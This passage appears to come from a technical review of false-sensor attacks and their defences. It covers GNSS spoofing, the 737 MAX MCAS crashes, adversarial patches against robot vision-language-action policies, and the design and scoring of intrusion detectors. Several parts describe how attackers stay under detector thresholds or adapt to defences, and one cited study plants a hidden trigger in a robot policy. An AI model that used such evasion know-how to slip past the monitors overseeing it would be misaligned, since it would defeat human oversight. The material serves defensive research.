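The AIS record is good evidence that the ship's position data were false, but much weaker evidence that this put the ship on the shoal. Unlike the yacht's gentle drift, a position 80 kilometres inland is something a crew would normally notice. The AIS record doesn't show whether they then steered by radar, by eye or by a chart that still looked plausible. The agreement between the firms adds little, since they were all reading much the same broadcasts. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*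 notes that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the cause, and the shipping association BIMCO writes that the ship "allegedly" grounded after spoofing. "Allegedly" seems right, because interference was present and probably contributed, but establishing more would take the bridge recordings and the crew's account.

Ships also run aground because of false positions without any interference. In June 1995 the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose soon after it left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, and the crew did not notice. Bhatti and Humphreys recount that the error grew to 31 kilometres. As the ship neared Nantucket, the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, because GPS had always been right before. Shipbuilders responded with clearer warnings of lost signals and a second receiver, which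 are sensible precautions against a loose cable but do not protect against spoofing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of software acting on one false sensor reading also involved no attacker. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each had a vane on either side of the nose to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wing can stall. When the measured angle was high, a program called MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one of the two vanes on any given flight.

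On the Indonesian aircraft, Lion Air flight 610, the vane in use read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's investigators found in 2019 that a repair shop had miscalibrated it and that mechanics had installed it the day before the crash. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off while the right one read about 15. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the American NTSB thought a bird had probably torn the vane off. The cause matters for assigning blame, but the design failed in the same way whatever had corrupted the reading.

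MCAS calculated correctly from the data it received, but it did not use the second vane, whose readings differed widely from the first's in both crashes. Boeing had relied on the pilots as the safeguard, assuming they would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off, so the tests made the pilots' task look easier than it was.

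The crews had an independent way to act, two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used them, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position and the aircraft so fast that they could not move the stabiliser back by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In terms of the Simplex architecture, the aircraft was still flying but no longer recoverable.

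The US regulator let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 with new software that compares the two vanes and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never so strongly that pilots can't overcome it with the control column. Comparing two vanes can't identify the faulty one, but this is acceptable because an airliner can fly safely without MCAS. An aircraft that depended on MCAS would need a third source for the angle. European regulators asked for one anyway, and Boeing agreed to add an angle calculated from other instruments.

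## Experiments on AI robot policies given false inputs or disturbed motors

The rule in MCAS was short enough that an engineer could work out in advance how it would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. Nobody can predict a trained policy's behavior that way, so researchers have to give it false inputs and record what the robot does. Most of these experiments use simulated arms that move objects on a table, and a few use real arms or walking robots.

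### How a small error grows

A robot's movements change what its camera and joint sensors report, so one wrong movement alters the inputs to every later decision. Many robot policies learn by imitating recordings of an expert doing the task. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that this makes them fragile because the recordings cover only situations that the expert got into. A small error takes the robot somewhere slightly different, where the policy has few examples to go on, and its next error may be larger.

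Suppose a false input pushes an arm 1 millimetre off course at every step, and the total deviation d, in millimetres, follows

d(t+1) = g d(t) + 1.

The factor g is the share of the old deviation that remains after the policy tries to correct it. With g = 0.5, the arm never strays more than 2 millimetres. After 50 steps, it is 5 centimetres off with g = 1 and 1.16 metres off with g = 1.1. The water level in the tank behaves as if g = 1. A policy may keep g below 1 close to the recordings but not further away, so a brief false input can do lasting harm if it pushes the robot far enough.

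*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of simple imitation-trained policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. More complex policies can reduce this growth. But if the system may be unstable on its own, no method that learns only from fixed recordings can rule out exponential growth.

The standard remedy, DAgger, lets the policy control the robot, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. The added data covers situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, but an attacker may steer the robot into different ones.

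### Early attacks on learned controllers

Researchers began attacking learned controllers before vision-language-action models existed. Many of these attacks targeted reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2020) recount in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* that Huang and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a policy's input at every step could badly degrade its behaviour. Behzadan and Munir attacked a policy without access to its internals by training a copy of it. Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to defeat the policy through the opponent's own actions in a shared simulation.

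Xiong and colleagues tested policies controlling simulated robots, vehicles and an F-16 fighter jet. They shifted the state of the system slightly and checked whether the policy then broke a safety limit, for example by letting a robot fall. The F-16 policy broke a limit in 0.01% of runs with random shifts and in 2.60% with a directed search for bad shifts, about 260 times as often. For a humanoid robot, the figures were 0.38% and 2.00%.

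The defence resembled a Simplex architecture, except that the detector and backup policy were learned. It prevented 83% to 100% of the violations, depending on the system. A new search against the defended policies found 97% fewer unsafe states for the F-16 but only 23% fewer for the humanoid. The detector had learned only from attacks found in the first search, and some states were impossible for any policy to recover from. The attacks moved the simulated machine itself, and its sensors reported the new state correctly. The experiments therefore measured how well a policy copes with a nudge, which is easier than coping with false sensor readings.

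### Altered scenes in front of the camera

Most attacks on vision-language-action models change what the robot's camera sees without altering the robot. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) put a printed patch in the workspace of a real arm running OpenVLA, an open-source model. The patch reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another, with 50 trials per condition on each task. The attackers needed some information from inside the model and a record of the start of a run, but they could not alter the robot's software.

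Under the same attack on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, OpenVLA failed 81% of the time on average. Compressing or blurring the images before the model received them barely helped, with failure rates of 79% and 80%.

These rates include tasks that the model would have failed anyway. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that OpenVLA failed 23% of LIBERO tasks with nothing added to the scene and 50% with a patch that had no deliberate design. Part of the harm therefore comes from having any unfamiliar object in view. Wang, Han and colleagues compared their printed patch only with a scene without one, so their real-arm trials cannot show how much of the drop from 72% to 12% came from the patch's design.

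A physical object can also make a robot policy fail. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a small textured ball near a pair of simulated arms and tested two models, π0 and RDT, on 13 tasks. The ball lowered average success by 31 to 40 percentage points. π0's success rate fell from 75% to 36% on a tidy table, and from 35% to 2% with changing lights and extra objects. On a real two-armed robot, over five tasks, π0 fell from 60% to 28% and RDT from 43% to 18%. The researchers designed the texture using only the models' outputs, so keeping the models' internals secret would not have prevented the attack.

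Success dropped by 14 to 19 points even when only one of the simulated robot's three cameras could see the ball. The other two cameras could not outvote it, as two good gauges on the tank could outvote a third, because each camera shows a different part of the scene and these models have no explicit step for discarding a suspect view.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes similar results for altered instructions and for false signals sent to the camera hardware. The leading models' performance dropped sharply on one benchmark it covers, VLA-Risk, which has 296 scenarios.

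### False joint readings and disturbed motors

A policy that receives both images and joint readings could in principle detect contradictions between them. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether current models do. It tested nine models in 881,500 simulated episodes, changing only the robot's hardware and setup. The table gives the success rates of four models, averaged over five strengths of each fault.

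| Fault | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Noise in the hand position reported to the policy | 97% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Movements too strong or too weak | 93% | 88% | 91% | 97% |
| Movements rotated by a fixed angle | 75% | 78% | 67% | 97% |
| Control loop running at the wrong rate | 85% | 42% | 66% | 56% |

False reports of the hand's position barely reduced most models' success. When Cui and colleagues completely corrupted the report given to OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, success on one group of tasks stayed at 97%. They then put the same kind of noise into the motor controller, the low-level software that carries out the policy's commands. A 2-centimetre error in the controller's estimate of the arm's position cut success from 96% to 47%. The policy probably finds the arm in the camera image and hardly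 uses the reported position, while the motor controller has no camera. These policies thus seem to ignore contradictions between the image and the reported position rather than detect them, which is harmless when the reported position is false but dangerous when the image is.

Other policies depend on different sensors. *PredVLA* (2026) tested a much smaller policy by replacing part of its input with data from an unrelated run. Replacing half of the visual data changed the success rate by less than 5 points on three groups of short tasks. Replacing a quarter of the joint data lowered it by 4 to 6 points on two of the groups and by 50 points on the third. An operator would have to test each policy to learn which false sensor would do the most harm.

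Disturbed motors harmed performance more than false joint reports in most of the LIBERO-RIG tests, and the size of the effect depended partly on the form of the commands. Most of these models command movements relative to the arm's present position, so errors can add up when every movement goes slightly the wrong way. X-VLA commands a target position, so the robot can keep correcting towards it. Cui and colleagues say this is probably why rotated movements hardly affected X-VLA. However, X-VLA did badly when the control loop ran at the wrong rate.

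A version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on altered images coped better with moved cameras but no better with rotated movements, which leave the image unchanged. The faults in these tests were random or fixed in advance, and each occurred alone. An attacker could combine faults and choose when they occur, so success rates would probably be lower under a deliberate attack on the motors.

### Checking the camera against the joints

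The separation between image and joint data can also serve as a defence. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, noticed that patches which work across many tasks disturb the model's perception of the robot. Some make part of the scene look like a second robot arm to the network, and others hide the real one. A patch cannot change the arm's actual position, which the joint sensors measure without a camera (proprioception).

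Their method first calculates where the arm should appear in the image, from the joint readings, the arm's dimensions and the camera's known position. The model divides each image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. From clean images, the researchers worked out in advance what these numbers typically look like for squares that show the robot and for squares that show the background. The method can then score every square for how much it resembles the robot and compare the two results:

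D = √(Σ wₖ rₖ²).

Here wₖ is square k's share of the total resemblance, and rₖ is its distance from the nearest square where the robot should be. If all the robot-like squares are where the joints place the arm, D is 0. If a patch five squares away accounts for 10% of the resemblance, D is √(0.1 × 25), or about 1.6. If it accounts for 60%, D is about 3.9.

When D exceeds a threshold, the method raises an alarm. It then hides from the model the squares outside the expected robot area that contribute most to the discrepancy, a few at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the method reaches its limit on how much to hide. The model needs no retraining.

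Wang, Xu and Li measured detection by the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks, the joint check scored between 0.95 and 1.00 against every attack on OpenVLA and π0. Detectors that used only the image did about as well against some patches. Against an attack on OpenVLA that added a natural-looking second arm to the scene, the joint check scored 0.97, the best image-only detector 0.78, and the other image-only detectors about 0.5.

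The defence also restored much of the lost performance. Under attack, OpenVLA completed at most 10% of the tasks in any group without the defence and 40% to 75% with it. On clean images, the defence hardly changed OpenVLA's success rate. A real arm that had to put a toy duck into a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. The defence detected the patch in all 20 defended trials.

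An attacker who knows about the check can try to design a patch that passes it, so the researchers tested patches designed with full knowledge of the method. The check could still detect the patches that stayed harmful, and those that escaped detection had little more effect than a patch of random noise. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one model, one group of tasks and one kind of attack, and Yin and Zhang's results show that even a patch not designed as an attack can cause extra failures.

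As with the tank's two gauges, a disagreement between the camera image and the joint sensors does not show which is false, and the method depends on Wang, Xu and Li's assumption that the joint sensors are correct. If someone changed the joint sensors' firmware so that they reported false positions, the method would look for the arm in the wrong place, treat an unaltered image as an attack, and might hide the real arm from the model. Wang, Xu and Li did not test this.

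The check also cannot verify objects that only the camera can see. The researchers acknowledge that a patch would pass if it made a cup look like a bowl but left the arm's appearance alone. They showed that the method withstands changes in lighting and background, but it also depends on knowing the camera's exact position, which changes if the camera is knocked. Cui and colleagues included knocked cameras in their tests because robots in use encounter them.

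### Retraining on attacked inputs

Another defence retrains the policy itself. Yin and Zhang found that a strong patch shifts the network's attention away from the gripper and the target object. Attention here means the weights that determine which parts of an image affect the next movement. They retrained OpenVLA's image-processing part on attacked images until its attention matched that of the original model on clean ones. The defence adds no delay when the robot runs, because all the work happens in training.

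They then ran 2,000 trials on a real arm, 100 for each of five tasks under each of four conditions. Average success was 71.6% without a patch, 23.0% with it, and 67.4% with the patch and the retrained model. An earlier retraining defence reached 40.6%.

In simulation, the earlier defence reduced the failure rate from 100% to 67% under the attack it was designed for, but the rate was 97% under Yin and Zhang's stronger patch. Their own retrained model failed 26% of the time, close to the original model's 23% without an attack, even though they redesigned the patch with full access to the retrained model. The same team built both the attack and the defence, and another group may find an attack they did not think of. The real-arm trials did not test the retrained model without a patch, so any loss of performance in ordinary use is known only from simulation, where it was negligible.

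Researchers usually train walking robots in simulation with random disturbances. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, instead used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to make the robot fall. This attacking network can alter the walking policy's sensor readings, its map of the ground, its commands and the force of the motors. Each alteration is limited in size, and the attacker loses reward for every moment it interferes, so it learns to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the first step of a staircase. The two networks train in turn, with one fixed while the other improves.

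In simulation, the attacking network made every run fail for policies trained with random disturbances, while the policy trained against it succeeded in 95.7% of runs. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with 20 tests on each surface, success rose from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes. Nobody attacked the real robot, so the improvement shows that it coped better with natural uncertainty, such as a loose surface or a slightly wrong map.

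A policy trained against small, bounded errors on every sensor channel has no guarantee against one channel that is completely false. It can learn to stay upright when its tilt reading is a few degrees off and still fall if the sensor keeps reporting that the robot is upright as it tips over. The theorems on attack budgets instead apply to an attacker who can make a few sensors report anything but cannot touch the rest.

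### Attack and defence programs that take turns

An attacker can study either kind of defence and try again. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this over eight rounds. AI coding agents wrote programs to attack or defend a simulated G1 humanoid that had to walk 3 metres over flat ground. After each round, the agents received the results and the opponent's tested program, and revised their own. The attacks sent false messages between parts of the robot's software. The defence could filter messages before they reached the walking policy and could also send commands, but the policy stayed the same throughout.

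Without an attack, the robot reached its goal in all 8 runs without the defence and all 8 with it. With an attack and no defence, it failed in 30 of 40 runs. The researchers then ran each attack three times against the defence, and the robot reached the goal in 25 of these 120 runs. That rate overstates the defence's effect, because 14 of the 25 successes came against attacks that had failed to stop the undefended robot. Against the 30 attacks that had stopped it, the defence succeeded in 11 of 90 runs (12%).

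The other 10 attacks had not stopped the undefended robot, but with the defence it reached the goal in only 14 of 30 runs against them. The defence seems to have made the robot easier to stop in those matches. Each attack ran only once without the defence, so chance may account for some of this. But the attackers had read earlier versions of the defence program, and they aimed several of their later attacks directly at it.

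For example, the defence rejected sudden large tilt readings, so an attacker increased the false tilt gradually. When the defence accepted only smaller tilts, the robot reached the goal in two of three runs. Later attackers kept false drift in other sensors below the limits. The slow false drift on the yacht had worked the same way.

The study also tested a simulated car running Autoware on an empty 60-metre road. The car reached the goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and collided in 6. In the third round, the defending agent added a program that took over the steering and brakes when the normal commands looked wrong, and the car reached the goal in all five matches. The program stopped intervening if it detected another source of commands on its channel. In the next round an attacker added such a source, and the car crashed.

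Benaharon and colleagues ran only one eight-round sequence for each robot, on very simple tasks, and assumed that the attacker already had access to the robot's internal messages. The exact proportions would probably change with a different task or a better-resourced defender, but the experiments show that a defence that works in one round may fail in the next.

### Failed tasks and physical danger

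Most of these experiments count completed tasks, so an arm that delivers the cup but knocks over a pan on the way counts as a success. The trials of the printed patch, the joint check and the retrained model report task success but do not count collisions or dropped objects. Yang and colleagues also measured how far the hands strayed from their normal path, which averaged 19% to 27% of the distance between the path's start and end. Deviations that large could easily cause a collision, but the study did not record whether any did. The work on humanoids comes closer to measuring danger because a fall can hurt someone.

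Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, counted safety violations separately, including damage to property or to the robot and misuse of dangerous items. They did not alter the sensors or instructions, but placed one extra object in the simulated scene where the arm was likely to hit it or pick it up. Across six models, 65% to 96% of runs contained the violation they were trying to provoke. They had adjusted the object's position up to ten times to get this result, so these rates do not estimate how often accidents would happen in a kitchen.

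In most of the unsafe runs, the arm was working on its task or had completed it. OpenVLA, which performs worst on ordinary tasks, had the fewest violations, and the much more capable π0.5 had the most, so a higher success rate does not imply a safer robot. One likely reason for this pattern is that some violations require several steps in order, and a weak model may fail before completing them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also trained a monitor on the model's internal signals, and it reduced violations by up to 59.5%.

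Stopping an arm can itself cause damage. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) tested a simulated policy with a hidden trigger that made the arm carry a certain box to a forbidden part of the table when the box was in view. The study interrupted the arm at different moments, including while it held the box, and counted incidents such as an object falling more than 10 centimetres, or a bystander object moving more than 5 centimetres or tipping by more than 45 degrees. A stop counted as successful only if there was no such incident, the arm did not let go of the box, and the hand stayed within 3 centimetres of its position when interrupted. Without the trigger, the policy trained to stop in this way completed 96% of its normal tasks, compared with 95% for a policy that had never had a hidden trigger.

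## Testbed studies of attack detection and recovery

Many of the learned robot policies kept acting on false inputs as if they were correct. In industry, a separate intrusion detector often monitors for attacks and either warns an operator or hands control to a backup. Researchers cannot safely test these detectors by attacking working facilities such as reservoirs, so they stage attacks on testbeds, simulators and recordings from a few small plants.

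### Network traffic and physics

One kind of intrusion detector watches the messages that pass between devices. It can catch commands from an unknown computer or messages in the wrong format, but not a correctly formatted order that makes no sense, such as running the tank's pump at full speed when the tank is nearly full. In *Safety-critical Cyber-physical Attacks*, Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) studied such attacks, which harm the physical process without causing any anomaly in the computers and networks around it.

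Physics-based detection compares the readings with a model of the process, as the dynamic monitors in the proofs do. A large disagreement means that the gauge, the pump, the data link or the model is wrong. This method also misses an intruder who has taken over a PLC but not yet used it, because the water level still matches the model. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) cites earlier work for the view that good detection needs both kinds of data, since some attacks show up in only one of them.

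### The residual and the cumulative sum

A physics-based detector measures the disagreement at reading k by the residual r(k). The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual is larger than a threshold. The cumulative-sum test also remembers earlier residuals:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b).

The sum S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it rises above a threshold τ. Engineers set the allowance b above the average residual in normal operation, so ordinary error leaves S close to zero.

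Suppose the tank's detector uses b = 0.05 metres and τ = 0.3 metres, and a false gauge reports a level 0.20 metres away from the prediction every minute. S rises to 0.15, 0.30 and then 0.45, so the alarm sounds at the third reading, when S first exceeds τ. A test that compares each residual separately with 0.3 would never trigger an alarm.

The difference between the two tests matters most against an attacker who knows the thresholds. If the model predicts each level from the last reported one, the attacker's errors add up. Under the single-reading test, the attacker can shift the reported level a further 0.3 metres from the true level every minute without raising an alarm, or 3.0 metres in ten minutes. Under the cumulative-sum test, the attacker can shift it by 0.35 metres once, which raises S to its threshold, and then by only 0.05 metres a minute, for a total of 0.80 metres in ten minutes.

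A lower threshold would limit how much an attacker could do undetected, but it causes more false alarms. If the fire brigade opens a hydrant and draws 2 cubic metres a minute more than the model expects, each reading is 0.10 metres below the prediction and S grows by 0.05 a minute. The false alarm sounds in the seventh minute with τ = 0.3 and in the third with τ = 0.1. But the lower threshold would detect the false gauge at its first reading instead of its third. Anand and colleagues list several variants of the test, including one that keeps separate sums for readings above and below the prediction, so that random errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

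A false-alarm rate given per reading can be misleading. At one reading a second, a detector that gives a false alarm on 0.1% of readings produces about 86 false alarms a day. If a real attack comes once in ten years, the staff will have started ignoring the alarms long before it happens.

### How much harm fits under the threshold

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different way to judge a detector. The experiments used SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized research plant run by the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The first attacks targeted the stage that controls the water's acidity. The cumulative-sum test caught all of them, including false pH sensor readings, a dosing pump that kept running while it reported that it was off, and several random attacks. The single-reading test missed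 the pump attack.

Urbina and colleagues gave little weight to that 100% detection rate, because it is easy to stage attacks that a detector will catch. An attacker who knows the model and the thresholds can keep every false reading just below the alarm threshold, so the detection rate against that attacker is zero by definition, however good the detector. They therefore measured how far such an attacker could push the process in a given time, and weighed this against the average time between false alarms.

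One SWaT tank closes its inlet at 0.8 metres and overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker has to hide a 0.3-metre rise in the water level to cause a spill. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. With the single-reading test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. With the cumulative-sum test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes was enough to prevent the spill. The researchers consider that rate tolerable, but it comes to eight or nine false alarms a day for a single tank, which might be too many for a utility with fifty tanks.

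The pH stage was harder to protect because its chemistry is strongly nonlinear. Below a pH of 5, the acid damages the plant's filter membranes. An undetected attacker could push the pH that low in less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model, and in more than five when it used the best nonlinear model. Every model only delayed the attacker. The comparison covered only detectors that gave false alarms at least every two minutes or so, a rate no operator would accept.

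To get realistic false-alarm figures, the researchers recorded traffic from a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. They could not attack the utility, so they calculated what an attacker might have done in ten minutes without being detected. The cumulative-sum test again allowed the attacker to do less. A model that predicted one signal from another that usually moves with it also allowed less, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

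False actuators were harder to hide than false sensors, because an attacker can choose a sensor's reading but has to guess how the process will respond to a motor. In a simulated power grid, a hidden actuator attack held the frequency well away from 60 hertz when the controller responded only to the present error. A controller that also added up past errors brought the frequency back, although the temporary deviation could still be large enough to damage equipment. False sensors did lasting harm with both controllers. A learned policy that sees only the latest reading cannot add up past errors, so it would presumably behave like the first controller.

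All of this assumes that the attack affects the residual. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep it at zero, as the theorems on undetectable attacks showed.

Some researchers look for signs of attack other than the size of the residual. The research portal CPS-VO describes a method that learns each sensor's noise pattern. In experiments on SWaT and on WADI, a water distribution testbed, it identified many sensors with more than 90% accuracy. It also caught attacks designed to evade ordinary statistical detectors, because the false readings lacked the right noise. An attacker who learned to imitate the noise might defeat it.

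### A surgical robot

In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon steers from a console. A reservoir's attack detector can take three minutes to reach a decision, but RAVEN II receives a new motor command every millisecond. Its safety software compared each command with a fixed limit, regardless of what the arm was doing at the time, and an attacker could alter a command after it had passed this check.

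The researchers added a model of the motors and of the three joints that do most to position the instrument. Before a command reaches the motors, the model calculates in about 0.011 milliseconds where the command would move the arm. Surgeons had advised that the instrument should never jump by more than 1 millimetre within 1 or 2 milliseconds. The researchers took the normal ranges of speed and acceleration from 600 fault-free runs. To limit false alarms, the detector acts only when motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed are all abnormal. It can then hold the arm in its last safe position or stop the robot.

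They tested it in 3,286 simulated attack runs, some with false input from the surgeon's console and some with false motor commands.

| Attack | Detector | Dangerous runs caught | False alarms in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False console input | Model of the arm | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| False console input | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| False motor commands | Model of the arm | 99.8% | 11.8% |
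| False motor commands | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The model caught far more attacks than the robot's own checks did, and caught them before the arm moved, whereas the robot's checks often responded only after the arm had jumped. It also had a higher rate of false alarms, and an emergency stop in the middle of an operation can harm the patient. In 13 runs with false console input, the robot's checks caught an attack that the model missed, so it makes sense to keep both. The model starts its prediction from the arm's present position, as measured by sensors on the motors. If those sensors gave false readings, it would calculate the movement accurately but from the wrong starting point.

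### Learned detectors on the SWaT recordings

Writing a physical model of a whole plant takes a long time, so most recent work trains a model instead. A typical learned detector learns to predict or reproduce recordings of normal operation, and treats a large error as a sign of attack. The error is still a residual, but it comes from a neural network instead of physical equations.

The usual test data come from SWaT, whose operators recorded 51 sensors and actuators over 11 days in 2015. They ran the plant normally for seven days and attacked it during the other four. *SRLR* (2025), a study of attacks on PLCs, reports 449,919 readings from those four days, 12.14% of them taken under attack. *PhaseNet++* (2026) counts 36 attacks and *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) counts 41, which suggests that the field handles its main benchmark inconsistently.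 *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) uses SWaT together with WADI, which has 127 channels, and HAI, a testbed that combines water treatment with a partly simulated power station.

Researchers usually report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) with recall (the share of attacked readings that the detector flagged). *Conditional Attribution* reports F1 scores between 0.926 and 0.975 on SWaT for five types of neural network, so the problem looks nearly solved.

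*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) followed several detectors through the whole recording and found weaknesses on individual attacks. Two detectors that had learned only from normal data hardly responded to one short attack. After a long attack ended, one of them took thousands of readings to return to normal. SWaT records about one reading a second, so an operator couldn't tell whether the attack was over for most of an hour or more. Detectors that had also trained on labelled attacks did better in both cases, but they missed a later attack that behaved unlike any in their training data.

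Detectors of malicious network traffic have the same weakness. Their reported detection rates are often above 99%, but developers usually train and test them on the same types of attack, and a plant's first real attack may well be of a type that nobody has recorded. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) left some attack types out of the training and found that detection rates for some of these fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

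### Scoring rules that flatter detectors

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the choice of detector. Many studies use point adjustment, under which a single alarm during an attack counts as detecting every reading in that attack. Kim and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that random anomaly scores can match the best published detectors under this rule.

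A calculation with the SWaT figures shows why. Suppose a detector ignores the plant and flags one reading in a hundred at random. Attacks in the recording last more than 20 minutes on average. If each lasted 1,000 readings, the detector would have a 99.996% chance of flagging at least one reading during an attack, so point adjustment would credit it with nearly all of the roughly 54,600 attacked readings. It would also give about 3,950 false alarms. Its F1 score would be about 0.97, inside the range of the five neural networks, compared with about 0.02 without point adjustment.

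Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, found that under point adjustment random predictions scored best in almost every comparison on SWaT and WADI. Without point adjustment, very simple methods, such as measuring how far a reading is from the nearest one in the normal recordings, mostly matched or beat complex neural networks. Linear approximations of the trained networks also did about as well as the originals. On these datasets, at least, the networks' complexity seems to help very little. Kim and colleagues had already found that an untrained network did about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment.

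*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains that the inventors of point adjustment expected an operator who gets one alarm to look at the surrounding data and recognise the whole attack. That is partly reasonable, but an operator who also gets 3,950 false alarms will not look at each one. The paper lists several fixes, including calculating precision before the adjustment, giving credit only if the detector flags a certain share of the attack, and giving credit only if the alarm comes within a set time.

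The adjustment rule also doesn't distort every comparison. *SRLR* scored detectors on a power-grid control system with and without the rule, which raised the best F1 score only from 0.992 to 0.994. A detector that already flags nearly every attacked reading has little to gain from the adjustment.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven of the replacement rules by giving them random scores on six sets of recordings, which did not include SWaT. No rule failed badly on a single random attempt. On the main set of 250 recordings, the attempt came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of recordings under any rule. The rules are less reliable when a researcher runs a detector several times and reports only the best result. Under the most lenient rule, the best of three random attempts came that close on a quarter of the recordings, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. For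 most rules based on precision and recall, the share was no more than 14% even after 41 attempts. Lyu recommends those rules and asks researchers to report how many runs they made.

Some newer studies have changed their methods. *PhaseNet++*, for example, does not use point adjustment and sets its alarm threshold from normal data alone. However, its custom test set has 2,080 normal windows and 546 attacked ones, so 21% of the windows are under attack, compared with 12% of the readings in the original recording. The F1 score depends on that share, so it is hard to compare with scores from other studies. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that the ranking of detectors can change greatly with the metric and the test procedure.

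Most of these scores leave out what matters most to a controller that has to act on the alarm: how far the process has moved by the time the alarm sounds. Under point adjustment, an alarm in the last second of a 25-minute attack gets full credit, even though the tank in the running example would have overflowed five minutes earlier. The rule with a time limit comes closer to what an operator needs. Urbina and colleagues' measure comes closest because it also allows for an attacker who adapts, which attacks in a recording can't do.

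### Watermarked commands

An attacker who has recorded a day of normal readings can replay them to hide what is happening in the plant, without needing a model of it. The Stuxnet malware did this at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. If the plant runs steadily, the old readings fit the prediction and the residual stays small.

Watermarking, in which the controller adds a small secret signal to its commands, exposes a replay attack because only the real process responds to the signal. In *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) class this as active detection, unlike detectors that only observe, which an attacker with a good model of the process can evade.

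On the tank, the controller might randomly raise or lower the pump's flow by 0.2 cubic metres a minute, which moves the level up or down by 1 centimetre. If random errors of about 2 centimetres disturb each measured change, one minute of data is not enough to detect a replay. The detector therefore takes the difference between each measured change and the change predicted without the secret adjustment, reverses its sign whenever the adjustment was downward, and averages the results. Over 100 minutes, true readings give an average of about 1 centimetre, with a typical error of 0.2 centimetres, while a replayed recording gives an average of about zero.

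The delay is a problem because the tank can overflow in 20 minutes. Doubling the size of the secret changes would make 25 minutes of data as informative as 100, but the pump would wear faster and the level would be less steady. Watermarking also depends on keeping the changes secret. An attacker who can read the commands on their way to the pump and has a good model of the tank can add the expected response to the false readings.

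### Recovery before a deadline

Detecting an attack does not by itself return a system to safety. Urbina and colleagues called the response to alerts one of the biggest open problems in the field. Four years later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, cited a review of 32 security surveys, only eight of which described any response to a detected attack. Most earlier recovery methods replaced the false readings with predicted ones and kept the original controller running, with no guarantee that the system would return to safety in time.

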